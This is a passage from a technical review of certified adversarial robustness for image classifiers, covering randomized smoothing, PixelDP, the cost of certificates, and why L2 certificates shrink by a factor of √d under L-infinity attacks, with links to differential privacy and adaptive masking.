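These certified accuracies now exceed some of the accuracies under attack from 2018. At radius 0.5, Mądry's network kept 56.1% accuracy under the attacks of Rony and colleagues, and both of the best two certified defences have a higher proven accuracy. At radius 1.0, Rony's L2-trained network kept 39.9% under attack, while Hedayatnia's network has a certified accuracy of 46.6%. Hedayatnia's network is therefore more robust at that radius, unless the difference, about three times the standard error, is due to chance.

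Adversarial training has also improved since 2018. Scionis and colleagues measured 77.1% for an adversarially trained network at radius 0.5, about 14 points above the best certified figures. This is a conservative figure for adversarial training, because larger networks usually do better. RobustBench does not rank smoothed classifiers, so they have no standard attack figure to compare with it.

On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 74% of images at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0, the usual L2 radius for that dataset. Clean accuracy was 79% for the two smaller radii and 68% for the largest. They tested only 100 images, so each figure could easily be off by several points. Sun and colleagues, using Carlini's method without fine-tuning, certified 64.4% at 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0, with 74.4% clean accuracy. Their system combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with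 a classifier of 305 million.

### How much of the gap comes from the proof?

SmoothAdv's true robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 lies between its certified accuracy of 63.4% and its clean accuracy of 80.1%. A better proof could raise the certified accuracy but not the clean accuracy. Rony's L2-trained network had 89.0% clean accuracy, so SmoothAdv's 9-point deficit is a real weakness. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) says that smoothing in general still certifies only against small attacks and lowers clean accuracy.

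Even without an attack, Hedayatnia's network has an accuracy of 75.2%, slightly below the adversarially trained network's 77.1% under attack, although a difference of 2 points could be chance with 500 pictures. SmoothAdv would fall behind if attacks could change its answer on just over 3% of pictures. Adversarial training therefore probably leads at this radius even when researchers attack both kinds of network.

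The remaining uncertainty, nearly 17 points for SmoothAdv, could come from a weak defence or a loose proof. Delattre and colleagues looked for looseness in two places. The first is the worst case that Cohen's formula assumes, in which the base classifier's answer flips abruptly at a flat boundary. A real network's scores change gradually. If the top label's score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, it needs a distance of at least 0.25 to fall from 1 to 0. With σ = 0.12 and an average score of 0.9, assuming this gradual slope instead of a sudden flip increases the two-label radius from 0.154 to about 0.180.

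That gain of 17% applies to a very smooth network with little noise. Delattre and colleagues estimated a rate of about 25 for a ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.25. With that noise level in smoothing too, the same calculation lengthens the radius by only about 0.1%. Gradual scores therefore explain little of the gap for this more typical network. In Cohen's worst case, every lost vote also lies in the direction of the attack, whereas a real network may lose votes in many unrelated directions, which could leave more room for improvement.

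The other source of looseness is the estimate of the vote shares. Cohen's procedure assumes that all votes not cast for the top label go to one rival. If the top label gets 45% and no other label gets more than 10%, the procedure certifies nothing, but the full formula with exact shares gives a radius of 0.58σ. Estimating all 1,000 ImageNet shares separately requires a wider margin of error for each one, which loses much of this advantage. Delattre and colleagues merged the unlikely labels, usually leaving three to five groups, and obtained tighter margins without extra runs. They say this doesn't fully explain the gap either.

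Their tests can divide the gap only approximately. They estimated the rates of change by searching for steep places, and the search may have missed the steepest, so the longer radii are estimates, not certificates. They also measured empirical accuracy with 40 steps of PGD and did not attack the smoothed classifier directly. They acknowledge that this probably made the classifier look slightly too robust, which would exaggerate the gap.

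### The cost of a certificate

Cohen's procedure took about 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one GPU, using up to 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation pictures this way would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

Newer hardware and smaller samples reduce computing time, but diffusion models add work to every run. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture for 10,000 copies, or about 39 GPU-hours for the 10,000 test pictures. Choosing the noise level separately for each picture raised the time per picture to nearly 23 seconds. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports better results than classical smoothing with a fraction of the computation that diffusion-based methods need.

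As with PixelDP, predicting a label alone needs only about 100 copies, far fewer than a certificate does. Stopping early on easy images also reduces computation. In Park's experiments, two methods that do this averaged 5,883 and 7,281 copies per CIFAR-10 image instead of 10,000.

### Predicting the radius instead

Sampling starts from scratch for every picture. RRISE replaces it with a second network, called a surrogate, that predicts the vote shares from the clean picture:

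1. Run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training picture and record the votes.
2. Copy the base classifier and retrain its last layer to predict those vote shares.
3. On a separate set of pictures, use sampling to check how far the surrogate overestimates the vote share of its chosen label. Pick an offset that covers these errors on a chosen proportion of pictures.
4. For a new picture, subtract the offset from the predicted share and put the result into Cohen's formula.

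The first step takes about 500 million runs on CIFAR-10, and each later certificate takes one run. The method therefore uses fewer runs in total after about 50,000 pictures, or after about 200,000 compared with the early-stopping methods.

The surrogate's guarantee is weaker than that of ordinary sampling. With ordinary sampling, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for any picture, including one chosen by an attacker, as long as the noise is random. The surrogate's failure rate is an average over new pictures drawn in the same way as those in step 3. Attackers choose pictures because they are unusual, so the average may not apply to them. Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest monitoring or recalibrating the system if its inputs change.

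Their main results also allow a failure rate of 25%. A stricter limit requires a larger offset, which restricts the radius even if the surrogate predicts a unanimous vote. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the offsets imply these limits:

| Allowed failure rate | Offset | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.06 |

On CIFAR-100, the offset is 0.57 at a 5% failure rate and 0.76 at 1%. The top share must still exceed one half after the offset is subtracted, so the surrogate cannot certify anything at those settings. Yet the paper lists the same certified accuracy of 33.9% at every failure rate, which is impossible under its own definition. The column probably shows ordinary accuracy. If so, the headline result that the surrogate comes within 0.84 points of full sampling is weak evidence about the radii.

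A further problem arises if the surrogate also supplies the labels, as Park and colleagues intend. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every picture within the radius, but this guarantee does not extend to the surrogate. The surrogate might therefore give a different label to a picture that an attacker has altered, even within the radius.

### Do certificates make a deployed system secure?

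Cullen and colleagues argue that certified defences do not yet lead. Researchers running an experiment know the correct labels, so they can discount certified answers that are wrong, but the owner of a deployed system cannot. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable warning is a missing certificate.

Cullen's group also think certificates could make matters worse. An attacker who sees a published radius knows which changes are certain to fail and can search elsewhere. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They worry, too, that people who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other safeguards. Software errors are another risk. The group cite differential privacy, where researchers found weaknesses in how programs rounded numbers even though the underlying proofs were sound.

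The main reply is that a proven lower bound still holds under every new attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates do not depend on the method of attack. Figures for adversarial training depend on the attacks used, and they can only fall as attacks improve. Better proofs can raise certified figures, as Cohen's formula did for PixelDP's radius. This is a strong reason to prefer certificates when comparing defences over many years.

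Whether certificates protect a deployed system depends mostly on what its owner knows about the attacker. If something limits the attacker's changes to less than the certified radius, the attack cannot have altered the predicted label, as with PixelDP's filter. Cullen and colleagues concede this, and the guarantee is useful even when nobody knows the correct label. Their objection is strongest when nobody can enforce the limit, because an attacker may then make a larger change or rotate the image.

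They also respond to the view that some protection is better than none, arguing that false confidence could cancel the benefit by making users less careful or drawing effort away from other defences. They support this prediction mainly by comparison with privacy guarantees and do not measure the effect in users of certified classifiers.

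## Why does an L2 certificate shrink under L-infinity attacks?

A proof that covers every change up to an L2 length of R also covers every L-infinity change up to R/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. That radius is 55 times smaller than R on CIFAR-10 and 388 times smaller on ImageNet. Lecuyer and colleagues thought that noise designed for L-infinity might avoid this loss, but three papers from 2020 proved limits on the idea. A better choice of noise can't remove the factor of √d if the certificate has to hold for any base classifier and uses only the vote shares.

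### Dividing by the square root of d

Suppose a certificate guarantees the label for every change with an L2 length of at most R. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of r can change each of the d input values by up to r, which gives an L2 length of up to r√d. The certificate covers all of these changes if r√d is at most R, so the certified L-infinity radius is R/√d. Certifying the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. Certifying the same radius on ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels requires an L2 radius of about 12.2.

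| Certified L2 radius | L-infinity radius on CIFAR-10 | L-infinity radius on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |
| 3.0 | 13.8/255 | 1.97/255 |

Current smoothing methods rarely certify an L2 radius large enough to give the L-infinity guarantee needed. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 1.75, which also certifies those images at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. On ImageNet, even an L2 radius of 3.0 guarantees an L-infinity radius of slightly less than 2/255.

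The converted certificate proves much more than L-infinity robustness requires. An L2 radius of 1.74 covers an attacker who changes any three values from 0 to 1, and a radius of 12.2 covers one who does this to 148 values. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 can do neither. One might expect a direct proof that ignored these extra changes to certify a larger L-infinity radius.

With Gaussian noise and only the vote shares, an L2 certificate of radius R can't guarantee an L-infinity radius larger than R/√d, where d is the number of input values. In the worst case that Cohen and colleagues identified, the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker brightens every value by the same amount, this classifier adds up all the values and returns label A when the sum is below some threshold. Its smoothed label changes once the L2 length of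 the change reaches R. Each value has then moved by only R/√d, so that is the exact L-infinity radius for this classifier.

### PixelDP's bounds for L-infinity

PixelDP can add its noise after the first layer, in which case the amount of noise depends on that layer's sensitivity. For L-infinity attacks and Gaussian noise, the designer needs to know how far an L-infinity change in the input can move the output in L2. Lecuyer and colleagues used two upper bounds for a layer that multiplies n inputs by a matrix W to give m outputs:

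- √n times the largest singular value of W
- √m times the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W

The √n bound comes from converting the input change to L2. A change of L-infinity size 1 across n inputs has an L2 length of at most √n, and the layer stretches that length by at most its largest singular value. The √m bound comes from converting the output change to L2. No output can move by more than the largest row sum of absolute weights, so the change across all m outputs has an L2 length of at most √m times that sum. Both bounds are valid, so the designer can use the smaller one.

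For example, a layer with two inputs might output their sum and their difference. Its largest singular value is √2, so the bound with √n is √2 × √2 = 2. The absolute weights in each row add up to 2, so the bound with √m is 2 × √2 ≈ 2.83. Raising both inputs by 1 changes the outputs by 2 and 0, which reaches the first bound, so the true sensitivity is 2. The exact sensitivity is harder to compute for larger layers, because the worst change shifts every input by the full amount, either up or down, and there are 2ⁿ combinations of directions. Lecuyer and colleagues describe tight bounds as computationally hard. If the noise is added directly to the pixels, W is the identity and both bounds equal √n, the same factor as in the conversion from L2.

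Lecuyer and colleagues also calculated the L2 radius PixelDP would need to match earlier certified defences for L-infinity. An MNIST picture has 784 values, so √d is 28 and an L-infinity radius of 0.1 corresponds to an L2 radius of 2.8. Two earlier defences had certified 91.6% and 65% of MNIST pictures at that L-infinity radius. PixelDP reached the same accuracies at L2 radii of only 0.19 and 0.39, which are about 15 and 7 times too small. On SVHN it needed an L2 radius of 0.56 to match an L-infinity radius of 0.01, but reached a similar accuracy only at 0.1. Cohen's formula roughly tripled the radius in the earlier worked example, and a gain of that size would not have closed any of these gaps. Lecuyer and colleagues called for PixelDP mechanisms designed for L-infinity that could also handle large networks.

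### A limit that applies to all noise

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) showed that every noise distribution has the same difficulty in L-infinity. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms, and there was some reason to hope so, because Laplace noise suits L1 attacks and Gaussian noise suits L2 attacks.

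The score gap is the top label's vote share minus the runner-up's. The designer wants noise such that, for any base classifier, no change of L-infinity size up to r alters the smoothed label of a picture whose score gap is above a threshold g. (Blum and colleagues write δ for g, but here δ is a privacy parameter.) Their proof that such noise must be large has three steps.

**The noise distribution must change little under any permitted shift.** The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. If the noise has the desired property, the distance between the original noise and the noise shifted by any permitted v is at most g. If the distance exceeded g for some v, the probability of some set S would be higher under the original noise than under the shifted noise by more than g, and we could build a base classifier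 that exploits the difference.

For example, let g be 0.5 and let S have probability 0.9 under the original noise and 0.3 under the shifted noise. The base classifier returns label A with probability 0.85 for points inside S and 0.35 for points outside it. At the original picture, the vote share of A is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8, so the score gap is 0.6. At the attacked picture, the vote share of A is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.5. The vote is tied and the label is no longer safe, although the original gap exceeded g. The same construction works for any set whose two probabilities differ by more than g.

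A total variation distance of at most g is the same as differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = g, where neighbours are images within r of each other. Lecuyer and colleagues showed that privacy is enough for robustness. This step shows that robustness for every base classifier also requires a form of privacy.

**Noise whose distribution changes little under a shift must be spread out.** If nearly all the noise on a line lay within s/2 of zero, then after a shift of length s, nearly all of it would lie within s/2 of s. The two distributions would hardly overlap, so their total variation distance would be close to 1. Blum and colleagues used Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, to show that the mean squared noise is at least s²(1 − g)/8.

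When g is small they could prove more. No interval of length s can have probability above g, so the noise has to spread over at least 1/g such intervals. They combined the two results into one formula that holds for every g:

mean squared noise ≥ (s²/200) · (1 − g)/g²

**Many permitted shifts are long in L2 and point in different directions.** A change that moves every value by r, some up and some down, has an L-infinity size of only r but an L2 length of r√d. The noise along that direction must therefore be spread over a distance of order r√d. This is true of every such pattern of ups and downs, and many of them are at right angles to each other. With four values, one such set is

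(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1)

We can double the size of such a set by writing each pattern twice in a row, once with the same signs and once with the signs of the second copy reversed. This gives d perpendicular patterns if d is a power of two, and more than d/2 otherwise. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the noise is at least the sum of its squared lengths along these directions. There are about d directions, each contributing at least a constant times r²d, so the total grows with r²d². Averaged over the d values, this gives

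mean squared noise per value ≥ (r²d/800) · (1 − g)/g²

Under L2 attacks, the longest permitted shift in any direction has length r instead of r√d, so the same sum is only of order r²d, or r² per value, and the required noise doesn't grow with the size of the image.

A few extremely noisy values could raise the average even if the rest had little noise. To rule this out, Blum and colleagues removed the noisiest value, applied the theorem to the rest, and repeated this. At least 99% of the values must have a variance that grows in proportion to d, although the guaranteed variance is smaller for the least noisy of them. They also concluded that independent noise must be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large draws are fairly common. That conclusion is too strong, because a sufficiently wide Gaussian satisfies their inequality and isn't heavy-tailed.

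### How much noise is that?

For a score gap g of 0.5, the factor (1 − g)/g² is 2, so the theorem requires a root-mean-square noise of at least r√d/20 per value. For Gaussian noise, the least favourable vote shares with a gap of 0.5 are 0.75 and 0.25, and Cohen's formula gives an L2 radius of 0.6745σ. Gaussian smoothing therefore needs a σ of r√d/0.6745.

The table gives both amounts for r = 8/255. It also gives a result from *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) for independent noise.

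| Noise per value, for radius 8/255 and score gap 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any noise (Blum and colleagues) | 0.087 | 0.61 |
| Minimum for independent, symmetric noise (Kumar and colleagues) | 1.23 | 8.6 |
| Enough, if the noise is Gaussian | 2.58 | 18.0 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. Gaussian noise with a σ of 2.58 is more than five times that. The classifier that Sun and colleagues tested already fell to 48.0% accuracy at a σ of 1.0. A stronger vote lowers the required σ, but not by enough. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, Gaussian smoothing needs a σ of about 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet.

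The minimum for arbitrary noise is about 30 times smaller than the Gaussian amount, and noise at the CIFAR-10 minimum of 0.087 barely harms a classifier. Much of this difference comes from the proof. Blum and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise their constants, and their combined formula is particularly weak for a gap of 0.5. Using the Chebyshev bound directly raises the two minimums to about 0.22 and 1.5. The theorem rules out a distribution whose required noise size stays fixed as pictures get larger, but not one that beats the Gaussian by a constant factor. The remaining difference isn't evidence that such a distribution exists.

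### Independent noise

Kumar and colleagues assumed that the noise in each value is an independent draw from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses the brightness classifier described above, which looks only at the sum of all the values. An attacker who raises every value by r moves the sum by rd. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. Measured against the noise, the attack therefore has a strength of r√d/σ, whatever the shape of the distribution. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

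r ≤ σ/(2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB)

for pA of at least one half. With votes of 0.75 and 0.25, the right-hand side is 1.41σ/√d, which is about twice the Gaussian certificate of 0.67σ/√d. Even this difference mostly reflects the crude inequality. A sum of many independent draws behaves almost like a Gaussian, so for any fixed shape of noise with finite variance, the true limit approaches the Gaussian certificate as d grows.

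The formula becomes very loose when the vote is nearly unanimous. For votes of 0.999 and 0.001, its upper limit on the radius is 22.4σ/√d, while the Gaussian certificate is 3.1σ/√d. Kumar and colleagues proved a tighter limit for a family of distributions that includes Laplace noise, Gaussian noise and, at one extreme, uniform noise. For the same votes, that limit is 10.5σ/√d.

A different distribution could still help if its noise disrupted networks' predictions less, since the top label would then get a larger share of the vote. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training a separate network on CIFAR-10 for each shape and amount of noise. For a given σ, the shape made almost no difference to the top label's share.

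Cohen and colleagues raise a more serious objection. Larger images often repeat information in neighbouring pixels, so a classifier can average the noise away. Doubling the width and height quadruples the input dimension d and doubles √d, but it also lets the classifier average four pixels into one, which halves the noise. If the noise level σ can grow in proportion to √d without reducing accuracy, the certified L-infinity radius stays the same.

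Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of resolution alone by comparing CIFAR-10 pictures at 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels, with σ fixed at 0.12. The larger versions had larger certified radii, even in norms where the formula divides by a power of d, because the networks became more accurate under noise. But people generally use larger pictures for harder tasks. With σ = 0.25, the certified radii on ImageNet were smaller than those on CIFAR-10 by nearly as much as the formula predicts, which is a factor of 7 for L-infinity. The loss is therefore a problem on the datasets researchers use, although it depends on how much of the extra detail the task needs.

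### Why cube-shaped noise does not help

Against L-infinity attacks, uniform noise between −b and b, drawn independently for each value, works much worse than Gaussian noise. Uniform noise seems a sensible choice because it is drawn from a cube, and the changes permitted by an L-infinity limit form a smaller cube.

The attacker's change moves the centre of the cube. If every value moves by 1% of the cube's width, the old and new intervals overlap by 99% in each dimension. Across all 3,072 dimensions, the overlap is 0.99 to the power of 3,072, or about four parts in a hundred trillion. Almost every noisy copy of the attacked picture therefore lies outside the original cube, so a base classifier can treat the two sets of copies completely differently.

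Kumar and colleagues turned this into a limit. A shift of r in every value leaves a share of 1 − (1 − r/2b)^d of the noise outside the overlap. The base classifier can give A to the points that only the original cube contains and B to those that only the new cube contains. The attack moves this share of votes away from A and the same share to B, so A can stay ahead only if the share is below one half. This requires

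r < 2b/d

The limit contains d where the Gaussian certificate contains √d, and it applies even when the vote is unanimous. For an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, b must be above 48, which means a standard deviation of about 28.

The same paper gives a limit of 2b/d for noise drawn uniformly from an L1 ball of radius b, and describes it as stronger. The comparison is misleading because the noise in each coordinate is itself typically of order b/d. If σ is the standard deviation of that noise, the limit is about 1.4σ and doesn't shrink as d grows. The general theorem of Blum and colleagues is more informative for this noise.

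*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) identifies which region of a given volume loses the least of itself when an attacker shifts it very slightly in the worst permitted direction. The answer is a Wulff crystal, a shape studied in physics since 1901 because it minimises a crystal's surface energy. For L2 attacks it is a ball. For L1 attacks it is a cube, where the attacker gains most by pushing on a single face. An L-infinity attacker can push the cube along its diagonal, which moves every face at once.

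The best noise shape for L-infinity is a rhombus in two dimensions and a twelve-sided solid in three. In high dimensions it is hard to sample from, but a ball comes close to matching it. Shifting a cube of volume 1 by a tiny r in every value moves about rd of its volume outside its original position, compared with about 1.65r√d for a ball of the same volume. At d = 3,072, the cube's figure is roughly 34 times the ball's. Yang and colleagues found in experiments on CIFAR-10 that ball-shaped noise certified L-infinity robustness better than cube-shaped noise.

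### Noise that depends on the picture

A designer could also use different noise for different pictures. Kumar and colleagues ended their paper by recommending this approach. Yang and colleagues proved a limit that covers it too, by allowing the noise distribution to depend on the input in any way at all. They place two conditions on a smoothing method:

- If the top label's vote share is at least 1/2 + s, the label must stay the same within radius r.
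- For any two inputs at least 1 apart in the chosen norm, some base classifier must give vote shares that differ by at least ℓ.

The second condition prevents the designer from adding so much noise that all pictures look the same. If s is small enough compared with ℓ, then r can be at most a constant times 1/√d under L-infinity. Gaussian smoothing achieves this rate, so no method that meets the conditions can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

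The proof compares how distances add up in L-infinity and in total variation. If d changes each move a different value in a picture by 1, their sum with random signs has an L-infinity size of 1, however large d is. In total variation, a sum of d comparable steps between noise distributions usually has a size of at least order √d. A smoothing method assigns a noise distribution to every picture, so it has to distort L-infinity distances by a factor of about √d.

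The result is more general than the other two, but it doesn't give values for its constants, so we can't use it to calculate a minimum noise level for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues' second condition, which they call very mild, is stricter in L-infinity than it sounds, because two pictures are 1 apart if a single value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. A good classifier doesn't need to tell those pictures apart. The theorem therefore doesn't directly rule out methods that discard fine detail. The same loophole appears when a larger picture merely repeats information.

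### The same problem in private data release

Privacy researchers knew about the factor of √d years earlier. Suppose a hospital records whether each patient has each of d conditions and wants to publish the number of patients with each condition. Replacing one patient's record can change every count by 1, which changes the list of counts by 1 in L-infinity, √d in L2 and d in L1. Hiding one patient is therefore the same task as hiding an L-infinity attack on d values.

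The amount of noise needed depends on whether δ may be above zero. For d = 3,072 and ε = 1, the Laplace formula used in PixelDP gives a standard deviation of about 4,300 per count with δ = 0, while the Gaussian formula gives about 270 with δ = 10⁻⁵.

*On the Geometry of Differential Privacy* (Hardt and Talwar, 2009) proved that with δ = 0 the noise per count must be at least of order d/ε. Changing up to k patients' records can produce a number of lists of counts that grows exponentially with d, all far apart. If the noise were small compared with k, the published answer for each list would usually land in its own region. But privacy allows k changed records to alter a probability by a factor of at most e^(εk), so the answer published from the original database must also land in each region with probability at least about e^(−εk). The regions don't overlap, so these probabilities can't add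 up to more than 1, and k must be at least of order d/ε. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) also proves a linear bound of this kind and notes that Laplace noise matches it up to a constant.

The argument fails when δ is above zero, because δ can absorb such tiny probabilities. The noise can then fall to order √d/ε, but not much further. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (Bun, Ullman and Vadhan, 2013) derives lower bounds from a technique for tracing illegal copies of digital files. If someone publishes sufficiently accurate counts for data marked in this way, a tracing program can identify at least one person in the database, which would violate differential privacy. *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) sharpens the bound to order √(d · log(1/δ))/ε per count. PixelDP's formula for Gaussian noise with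 a sensitivity of √d has the same dependence on d, δ and ε.

Steinke and Ullman also studied cube-shaped noise, whose density depends only on its L-infinity size. This noise is optimal up to a constant for δ = 0, which is a stricter privacy requirement than a robustness certificate needs. Its largest error is smaller than that of Laplace noise by a factor of log d, but is still of order d. Using it to hide changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1 would make the largest noise value about 96 on average.

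Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, applied these privacy results to smoothing. They defined robustness through Rényi divergence, as Li and colleagues had done, and judged each kind of noise by the expected size of its largest value. For L-infinity, Gaussian noise came within a factor of order √(log d) of their lower bound, while the cube-shaped noise exceeded it by a factor of order √d. Yang and colleagues object that this definition of robustness is non-standard and that limits proved under it don't carry over to the usual one. The objection is sound, because the divergence condition is sufficient but not necessary to keep a label stable. The theorem of Blum and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, since it starts from the stability of the label.

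### What the theorems assume

All three limits on smoothing assume that the certificate must hold for any base classifier. The proofs use artificial classifiers. One compares total brightness with a threshold, and others handle two overlapping noise distributions in the worst possible way. A network trained to recognise animals probably behaves like none of these, but the certificate must cover them all because it makes no assumptions about the network.

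The limits also assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares at the picture being certified. Kumar and colleagues say that more information about the classifier could give larger radii. Yang and colleagues proved their theorem for two labels and suggest that a method designed for many labels might avoid its limit. Current certificates don't, because they consider only the top two labels and bound each one's vote share separately. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dimensions before adding the noise.

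None of this means that smoothed classifiers are easy to attack in L-infinity, because the theorems limit only what a certificate can prove.

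## Can a privacy-style guarantee still be made to work for L-infinity?

A privacy-style guarantee can work for L-infinity, but so far only for small radii, and mainly for images in which most of the content is irrelevant to the label. A better noise distribution cannot remove the factor of √d, so later defences either discard part of the image or use more information than one set of vote shares. Of these, adaptive randomized smoothing relies most on privacy theory. It uses a first noisy view of the image to decide which parts to keep.

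### Adding up several noisy looks

Ordinary smoothing adds noise once per vote. Lyu and colleagues instead give the network several copies of the same picture in sequence, each with fresh noise, and the result from each copy affects what the network computes next. To certify such a network, they need to know how much all the noisy copies together reveal about an attacker's change.

For a single look with Gaussian noise, this depends only on μ = r/σ, the L2 length of the change divided by the noise. For several looks, Dong and colleagues had already proved that an attacker who sees all the outputs can do no better than one who sees a single Gaussian output with

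μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₖ²)

This is the usual rule for combining measurements. Two independent readings with noise σ₁ and σ₂ are as informative as one reading with noise σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². By the theorem, the rule still holds when the second computation depends on the first output, as long as each step stays within a μ that the designer fixed in advance. Privacy researchers call this adaptive composition.

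Putting the combined μ into the one-step certificate gives an L2 radius of

r = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₖ²))

Two looks, each with noise of 0.707, therefore certify the same radius as one look with noise of 0.5, if the votes are the same. Adapting the second look to the result of the first does not reduce the certified radius.

### Masking the picture before the second look

Lyu and colleagues used this freedom to build a defence against L-infinity attacks. To produce one vote, it works as follows:

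1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to every value of the picture x.
2. Give the noisy picture to a small network, which returns a mask w with a weight between 0 and 1 for each value.
3. Multiply the original picture by the mask, value by value, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂‖w‖₂/√d.
4. Average the two noisy pictures, weighting them at each value so that the remaining noise is as small as possible, and classify the result.

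A mask of all ones has an L2 length of √d, so the second look gets the full noise σ₂. A mask that removes most of the picture is shorter, so the second look gets less noise.

To find the certified radius, suppose an attacker can change every value by up to r. In the first look, the change has an L2 length of up to r√d, so μ₁ = r√d/σ₁. In the second look, the mask multiplies the change to each value by that value's weight, which leaves a length of at most r‖w‖₂. The noise is also proportional to ‖w‖₂, so the mask cancels out and μ₂ = r√d/σ₂. Composition then gives an L-infinity radius of

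r = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2√(d · (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)))

The factor of √d is still there. If σ₁ and σ₂ are both √2 · σ, as in all of Lyu's experiments, the formula is the same as for ordinary smoothing with noise σ, so the defence can improve on ordinary smoothing only by making the votes more decisive.

That gain can be large. With σ = 0.5 and a mask that keeps one tenth of the values, the first look has noise of 0.707 and the second has 0.224. Averaging them leaves noise of 0.213 on the values the mask keeps, less than half of the 0.5 that ordinary smoothing would add for the same guarantee. If the mask keeps everything, the averaged noise is also 0.5, so there is no gain.

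The trick does not work in L2 because an attacker can use the whole budget on the values that the mask keeps. The largest possible change is then as big as it was without the mask, and the second look needs its full noise. An L-infinity attacker has a separate limit for each value, and so cannot move the allowance for masked values to the values that remain.

Pasting a CIFAR-10 picture onto a useless background three times as wide and three times as high multiplies the number of values, d, by nine, so ordinary smoothing needs three times the noise to certify the same L-infinity radius. With a perfect mask, the noise on the original picture would rise by only 34%, and by less than 41% however large the background grew. But the mask network has to find the picture in the first look, through noise that grows with √d, and at some point it will fail.

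### What masking gained in practice

Lyu and colleagues tested nearly this case. They placed CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions along the edges of larger photographs, and compared adaptive smoothing with ordinary smoothing and with a fixed mask, which training chooses once for all pictures. These are the accuracies without an attack for σ = 1.0:

| Width of the whole picture | Ordinary smoothing | Fixed mask | Adaptive mask |
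|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels (no background) | 48.0% | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| 48 pixels | 42.5% | 45.1% | 47.6% |
| 64 pixels | 41.3% | 40.0% | 50.4% |
| 96 pixels | 33.8% | 36.9% | 56.3% |

The adaptive network became more accurate as the background grew, because the mask could remove a larger share of the image and the second pass needed less noise. The factor of √d still applies to its L-infinity radius, so with σ fixed, the same vote certifies a radius at 96 pixels that is a third of the radius at 32.

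Plain CIFAR-10 images contain little to remove. The fixed mask led by 73.9% to 72.6% at σ = 0.25 and by 64.8% to 64.0% at σ = 0.5, but these tests used only 200 images, so the differences could easily be due to chance. On all 10,000 test images at σ = 0.25, adaptive smoothing reached 77.7% and well-tuned ordinary smoothing reached 77.2%.

The most impressive results come from CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. The task was to say whether the mouth is slightly open, and the team cropped the photographs at random so that the mouth could be almost anywhere. A fixed mask was useless and kept nearly the whole picture, whereas the adaptive mask concentrated on the area around the mouth. The team used the ImageNet photographs as they were.

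| Dataset and σ | L-infinity radius | In units of 1/255 | Certified, ordinary smoothing | Certified, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.51 | 68.3% | 84.7% |
| CelebA, 0.5 | 0.004 | 1.02 | 45.0% | 79.3% |
| CelebA, 1.0 | 0.008 | 2.04 | 21.3% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 48.9% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 0.005 | 1.28 | 21.7% | 23.1% |

The 34-point gain on CelebA is far too large to be chance, but the task suits the method unusually well. The ImageNet gains of about 1.5 points are probably a better guide to ordinary photographs. The radii are also small. At σ = 1.0, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify a radius of only about 2.5/255, below the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255.

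Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing, because each vote needs a mask as well as a label.

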